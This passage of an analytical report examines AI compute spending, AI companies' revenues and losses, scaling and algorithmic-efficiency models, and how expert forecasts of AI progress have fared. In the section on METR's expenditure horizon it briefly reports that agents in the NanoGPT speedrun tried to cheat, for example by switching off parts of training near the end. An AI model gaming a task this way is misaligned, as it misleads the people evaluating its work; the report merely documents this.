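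4. Spending can't outgrow revenue for long, and it can't outgrow the economy at all.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold. At those rates, spending has to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4). A company that pays $1 billion for a training run today would pay about $160 billion for one four years later.

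Training costs have risen less steeply than that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that were among the largest of their time and found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It counted energy and the hardware's loss of value during the run, rather than its full price, because a developer can reuse the chips. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, so a developer needs far more capital than the cost of a run suggests.

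On that trend, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, which fits the trend reasonably well. The trend gives about $310 million for that date, and Cottier and colleagues' alternative method, which uses rental prices, gives figures about twice as high.

Developing a model costs more than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments and failed attempts raise the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. In the four models they studied most closely, staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, and energy made up 2% to 6%. High electricity prices are therefore a much smaller obstacle than a long wait for a grid connection.

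### When spending would outgrow the economy

In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned up to $725 billion in capital expenditure for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The Financial Times calculated that this was 77% more than in 2025. The total has since risen to nearly $750 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

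If spending grows 77% a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. Even with spending rising this fast, capacity grows much more slowly than the fivefold rate in the first step of the argument.

The table below starts at $725 billion and continues the 77% growth rate. It assumes that world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year, including inflation.

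| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 23% |

People, companies and governments invest roughly a quarter of world output in everything from houses to railways. If the four companies' spending kept growing at this rate, it would take up nearly all of that investment by 2033, so growth this fast has to end before then. It will probably end before 2030, when the companies would already need about a fifth of the world's investment. AI might make the economy grow faster, but even if world output grew 20% a year instead of 5%, the companies' spending would reach a quarter of it only about two and a half years later.

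Forecasts for 2027 imply slower growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, about 55% more than this year's total for the four. SpaceX, which is not among them, plans a much steeper rise. It intends to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, after investing $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

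Investors could limit growth long before the size of the economy does. A company's free cash flow is the cash left after it pays for operations and capital expenditure. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

The others have to cover the difference with savings, debt or new shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise another $180 billion between them. The rating agency Moody's has warned that such spending could "threaten credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. But Moody's also called many of these companies' balance sheets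 pristine, so most of them can still borrow a great deal.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than data-centre spending. According to Parekh's (2026) review of the company's share prospectus, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar it earned in early 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

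Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The company recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic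 had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay the early bills, but it needs revenue to keep growing to pay the later ones. The company expects growth to slow, possibly significantly.

OpenAI loses much more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss shrank relative to revenue but still exceeded it.

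OpenAI's plan to close that gap depends on years of rapid growth. It told investors that it expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year. Over those five years, OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion and spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports $262 billion in other costs, which leaves a shortfall of $278 billion. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would run out in 2028.

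These projections are hard to rely on. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, so it can change greatly depending on which period is used and what counts as a sale.

### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

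Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which need compute of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore limits progress both by making training runs smaller than they would otherwise be and by slowing improvement in methods.

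Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, halving the growth rate of compute, measured in doublings per year, therefore also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The next table applies this rule to two initial doubling times for the horizon: seven months, from that period, and 3.6 months, reported for METR's newer tasks. It assumes that compute was growing fourfold a year before the slowdown.

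| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 11 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.4-fold (spending stays flat and only chips improve) | 29 months | 15 months |

To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods barely changed. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as their model requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. The fit improved after they corrected for how efficiently each AI model had used its compute. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive, and they inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

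They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because the tasks AI models can complete that reliably are shorter and more of the growth has to take place after the slowdown begins.

The best evidence against these dates is the acceleration at Anthropic, much of which METR attributed to AI's help with research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute rather than labour limits research. They say their model would fail if AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. In an extension of the model that includes researchers as well as compute, growing numbers of AI researchers could make up for part of a slowdown.

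METR staff had expected something between these positions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, but that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The newest models have since reached horizons of that length on tasks with checkable answers.

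### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Companies need less money if better methods reduce the compute required for a given result. Estimates of the rate of reduction differ widely. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition network had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

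Over four years, the lowest of these rates would make compute 8 times as effective and the highest about 250 times. The rates differ partly because the researchers measured different tasks, and image recognition, text prediction and long tasks may improve at different rates. Gains at the leading companies are also hard for outsiders to measure because the companies keep many of their methods secret.

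A method's benefit can also depend on how much compute the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing individual innovations from small models. The innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from switching from an older recurrent design to transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run, so a developer who kept to small runs would have gained much less.

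So efficiency could depend on compute, both because researchers need chips to test ideas and because some ideas help only in large runs. What happens when budgets stop growing depends heavily on how strong this dependence is.

At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, effective compute rises about 14-fold a year: 3.6-fold from spending, 1.4-fold from chips and 2.8-fold from algorithms. If spending stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still rise 3.9-fold a year. Progress would then fall to about half its former pace, provided each tenfold increase in effective compute brought the same gain as before. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the pace would fall to about a fifth.

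### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere before starting her own company, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for instance, outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. She thinks developers who rely on size alone neglect better data, more computation when the model runs and better ways for people to work with it.

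An older forecast supports her. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs it wrote from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise the share to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. The best result at the time was already higher than those figures, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. Anyone who used the forecast to decide what was affordable would have been far too pessimistic.

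But comparing parameters exaggerates the point. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but by the six-operations rule it used about a fifth of the training compute. Better methods clearly helped, but the small model also used a lot of training compute for its size.

When a new small model outperforms an old large one, the result also doesn't show whether the new method would benefit from more compute. To find out, researchers have to train small and large models with the same method, and the larger ones usually do better. Hooker's examples are good evidence that money is not the only source of progress, but much weaker evidence that more money has stopped helping.

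### Will cheap models catch up?

*Meek Models* goes further and argues that big spenders will eventually lose most of their advantage. It imagines a small developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run and a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The loss follows a formula of the Chinchilla type, where C is effective compute:

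L = 1,070/C^0.155 + 1.7

The leader pulls ahead at first, but each increase in its budget removes less of the remaining loss, while better chips and algorithms keep helping the small developer. After about three years, the gap begins to close.

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
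| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about $110 trillion | 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 0.01 |

The irreducible loss is the same in both developers' totals, so its uncertain value doesn't affect the gap between them. The exponent matters more, because with the smaller one from the 2020 scaling laws, the gap keeps widening for about ten years. The process also takes so long that by the last row of the table, a single training run would cost nearly a year of world output.

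If the argument is right, a company that pays billions for a small lead may not keep it long enough to earn the money back. Gundlach and colleagues find some support for this in the market, where the gap in scores between the best models and those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute. Those data were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

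The gap in ability may not close along with the gap in loss. The formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data. They also note that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps, because small differences in reliability multiply. In a contest, such as finding a flaw in software before its owner does, a slightly better model might win most of the time.

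In the model, the small developer also gets every new method immediately and in full, but leading companies keep their best methods secret. Gundlach later found that algorithms had improved much more slowly for small models than people had assumed, which leaves less of the shared progress that lets the small developer catch up. Convergence looks more likely for users, who can rent a model at a falling price, than for developers who train their own.

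### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It estimates that better algorithms produced about a threefold gain each year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

But people use newer models on harder tasks, which take many more tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the new task needs 30 times as many tokens, the bill triples. Tables of the best benchmark scores can hide this increase because they usually leave out what each score cost.

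Toby Ord asked in an essay whether the costs of AI agents are also rising exponentially. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the time the task would take a person, which gives a kind of hourly wage. In METR's data from 2025, agents tended to be cheap on tasks well within their range and much more expensive near the limit of what they could do. A longer time horizon is worth less if reaching it costs as much as hiring a human expert. Ord considered the evidence for a rising trend moderate because it covered only a handful of models.

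METR's expenditure horizon compares these costs directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 made a 1.5% gain with a budget of up to $10,000. A person would need about $3,750 to match that and could gain roughly 4% with the full $10,000. The human figures assume that each 1% takes a person about 16 hours at $150 an hour, an estimate METR calls very uncertain.

The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, though many were small adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of training just before the end. All six models in the test are now outdated, so newer ones may be better value. METR tested agents working alone, but a researcher who gives an agent only the tasks it does cheaply could get more for the money than either would alone. METR has not yet measured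 that arrangement, and it warns that people working with AI have sometimes done worse than people without it.

### Whether the returns justify the spending so far

AI does not yet bring in enough revenue to pay for the data centres that companies are building, but that revenue is growing fast enough that the investment may still pay off. If this year's $750 billion of equipment and buildings lasts five years on average, the owners need to recover $150 billion a year to break even, before paying for electricity or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates, and they have many other costs.

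The owners have other sources of revenue. According to Business Standard, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's rose 39%, to $46 billion. Together, these increases come to about $114 billion a year. Alphabet also reports more demand for its data centres than it can meet, which makes it less likely that the industry has already built too much. Microsoft's AI products were bringing in $37 billion a year by April, more than double a year earlier, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Meta has no cloud business to rent out its capacity, so it depends on AI improving its own products.

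Adding the cloud companies' revenue to the AI developers' would count some of the same money twice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts, reports that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google Cloud about $115 billion, according to Parekh. Suppliers also invest some of the money back in the developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. Strong cloud sales therefore reflect demand from AI developers as well as from the customers who must eventually cover the costs.

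Investors disagree about how much AI is worth. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its IPO, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

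The disagreement is partly about how good AI has to become. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who thinks only human-level AI could justify the spending proposed for the next decade. The analyst Benedict Evans replies that AI can pay off by changing advertising, search and software, and that oil and gas companies invest about $600 billion every year. The four largest AI spenders have now passed that figure, but Evans is right that an industry of this size can exist. Unlike investment in oil and gas, however, much of the investment in AI depends on customers who have yet to appear.

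Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks progress is unlikely to stall but warns that a stall could cause a financial crash, because investors are counting on steady advances. Conversely, if investors lost confidence while models were still improving, companies would have to cut their spending on compute, which would slow progress.

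## What experts predicted, and how the predictions fared

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This can make most AI researchers look more pessimistic than Bengio, but someone could doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still expect fast progress for years.

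AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly at universities and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and 55% chose reasoning, 36% *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31% robots and other physical systems. If a third of respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people, all with an interest in the subject.

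TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* made the result sound broader by attributing the 76% to all 475 respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made it sound narrower by changing "current AI approaches" to "language models" in its headline. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could have meant pre-training alone or pre-training plus the new reasoning methods.

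Many respondents seem to doubt neural networks of any size. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules and logic. Some of these researchers work on symbolic techniques, and few academics can afford to train large models, so the respondents have professional reasons to hope that scale is not enough.

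### The Stanford panel and the forecasting panel

The Stanford AI100 panel had 20 more months of evidence. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting limits on data and compute, so the frontier is moving towards reasoning and inference. The last is that AI has progressed at unprecedented speed and that few people predicted where it would be today. According to Constantin, the panel thinks frontier compute costs too much and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

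The panel found limits to scaling but did not find a slowdown. Its report came out 12 days before OpenAI published the losses showing that pre-training had improved sharply in 2026.

The two reports are not independent. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the Stanford panel and sat on AAAI's. Peter Norvig of Google served on the Stanford panel and contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI. The 12 Stanford panelists also include Hooker, who had already argued against relying on scale.

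The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for probabilities and dates, which makes the forecasts easier to score. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

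The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these forecasts imply an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The experts disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most of those forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

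The wording of the questions also matters. In one early question, panelists estimated what share of their colleagues would eventually choose each of three scenarios. A panelist who was certain of rapid progress but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree would have answered 75% for that scenario, even though their own probability was 100%. Critics objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as probabilities, and the institute revised the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

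### Marcus, LeCun, Bengio and Amodei

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models are unreliable on unfamiliar problems because they lack explicit symbols, which would let them apply a rule to any case, and because they have no model of the world that they can update as facts change. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and doesn't claim that AI in general must stall. He has founded AI companies, and his books and newsletter depend partly on his reputation as a critic.

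Yann LeCun thinks text is not enough to teach an AI system to predict the consequences of its actions and plan. He thinks it needs data that shows how objects move and what actions do, such as what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly 2 megabytes a second the optic nerves have delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds systems that learn from such data, so he now has a financial interest in being right.

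Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, expects progress to continue but thinks researchers could run into an unforeseen problem and fail to solve it quickly. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and its work is more urgent if AI advances quickly.

Amodei expects progress to accelerate. In a January 2026 essay, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities even as the public mood changed. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research and that models might build their successors without people within one or two years. His company's share price depends on such expectations. METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic gives some outside support to his claim about research, but not to his timeline.

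Marcus and LeCun mainly address what the method can ever do, while Bengio and Amodei mainly address how fast AI will improve. A year of rapid progress is therefore much stronger evidence for Amodei's view than against LeCun's.

### "Hitting a wall" in 2022, 2024 and 2025

In March 2022 Marcus wrote in a Nautilus essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, because models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also predicted that progress would require symbols.

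GPT-4 was a fair test of the first claim, since it came out a year later and owed much of its improvement to larger pre-training. It did far better than its predecessors on tests of reasoning, and its loss on OpenAI's code was clearly lower than GPT-3.5's. Scaling had not stopped working at the point Marcus suspected. He was right that models would keep making false statements. The two sides still disagree about symbols. Current models often write and run ordinary computer programs, which Marcus counts as the hybrid he asked for and others see as a neural network that has learned to use a tool.

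LeCun made a more specific prediction in a January 2022 interview. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By the end of that year, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about it correctly. The prediction failed, although one correct answer doesn't show that text alone can teach a robot to clear a table.

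The claims of late 2024 were about pre-training. Sutskever and the reports about Orion were partly right about the models OpenAI released over the following year, but the broader claim no longer held after loss fell in 2026. Marcus said in November 2024 that the reports confirmed his view. He also predicted that language models would become a commodity, that price wars would keep revenue low and that profits would be elusive. Anthropic's rapid growth since then shows that he was badly wrong about revenue. His forecast about profits has held up much better, since both Anthropic and OpenAI made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026.

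The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument over whether AI progress was slowing. Altman had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only slightly better than what they already had, and some wanted the older GPT-4o back. On the first day, a fault in the program that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning one made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The improvement also looked much smaller to people who had used o3, released four months earlier, than to those who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.

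The computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility in The New Yorker that AI would not get much better. He wrote that if the moderate view was right, the next few years would bring "steady but gradual advances", with dramatic change in a few fields such as programming. Marcus wrote in The New York Times that AGI by 2027 now looked unlikely.

Newport was right about programming, but "gradual" is hard to reconcile with progress in mathematics, where the best models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest tier to almost all of it in 14 months. The Epoch index kept rising at about its earlier pace. Marcus's forecast covers another year. The reaction to GPT-5 was also weak evidence about scaling, because the model had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

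Predictions that progress would soon slow overall have done badly since 2022. Predictions that pre-training alone would fall short are harder to score, because developers changed the method in 2024. The success of the new methods doesn't show whether the old one would have been enough. Testing a very large 2026 model without long chains of thought or reinforcement learning would settle the matter, but nobody has published such an experiment.

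### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI 2027 scenario, from April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of fast progress. In it, AI can do all the coding work of the best human programmers by March 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median date of 2028 when the scenario came out.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the March 2027 milestone would become 35, delaying the milestone by a year to about March 2028. Most critics of the scenario expected a much longer delay.

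The grade covers only 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. The 80% time horizon that METR measured in May 2026 was well short of the scenario's figure for July. But METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, when AI roughly doubles the speed of algorithmic progress at the leading company. That estimate, however, measures capability as a whole and includes the effects of causes other than AI.

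Amodei also predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October he said the first prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, though he had not originally limited it to those companies. Both predictions were wrong for the software industry as a whole. In 2024 he wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Because he added that it might take much longer, that statement is almost impossible to refute.

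Forecasters without a company to promote have made the same kind of mistake. When predictions in an earlier competition on the forecasting site Metaculus were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value was more often below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

### Forecasts that benchmarks overtook

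Experts have more often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. It included some short-term questions that can now be scored. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

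| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters also did worse than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were not about AI, so this result only modestly supports extending trends in AI.

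The institute's newer panel also underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less striking than the percentages suggest. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

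Forecasting has followed a similar course. In 2025 the forecaster behind the newsletter Telling the Future wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extended the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson still put professionals slightly ahead in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), an analysis of a separate Metaculus tournament from the same month.

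A forecast from the spring 2026 survey will soon show whether experts have adjusted. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. METR's result for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly reached that figure before the survey closed. Yet the same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, even though going from 3.4 hours to eight would take only about nine months at the pace they had just predicted. Unless they doubted that such a horizon could be measured, they were forecasting a sharp slowdown that should become visible during 2027.
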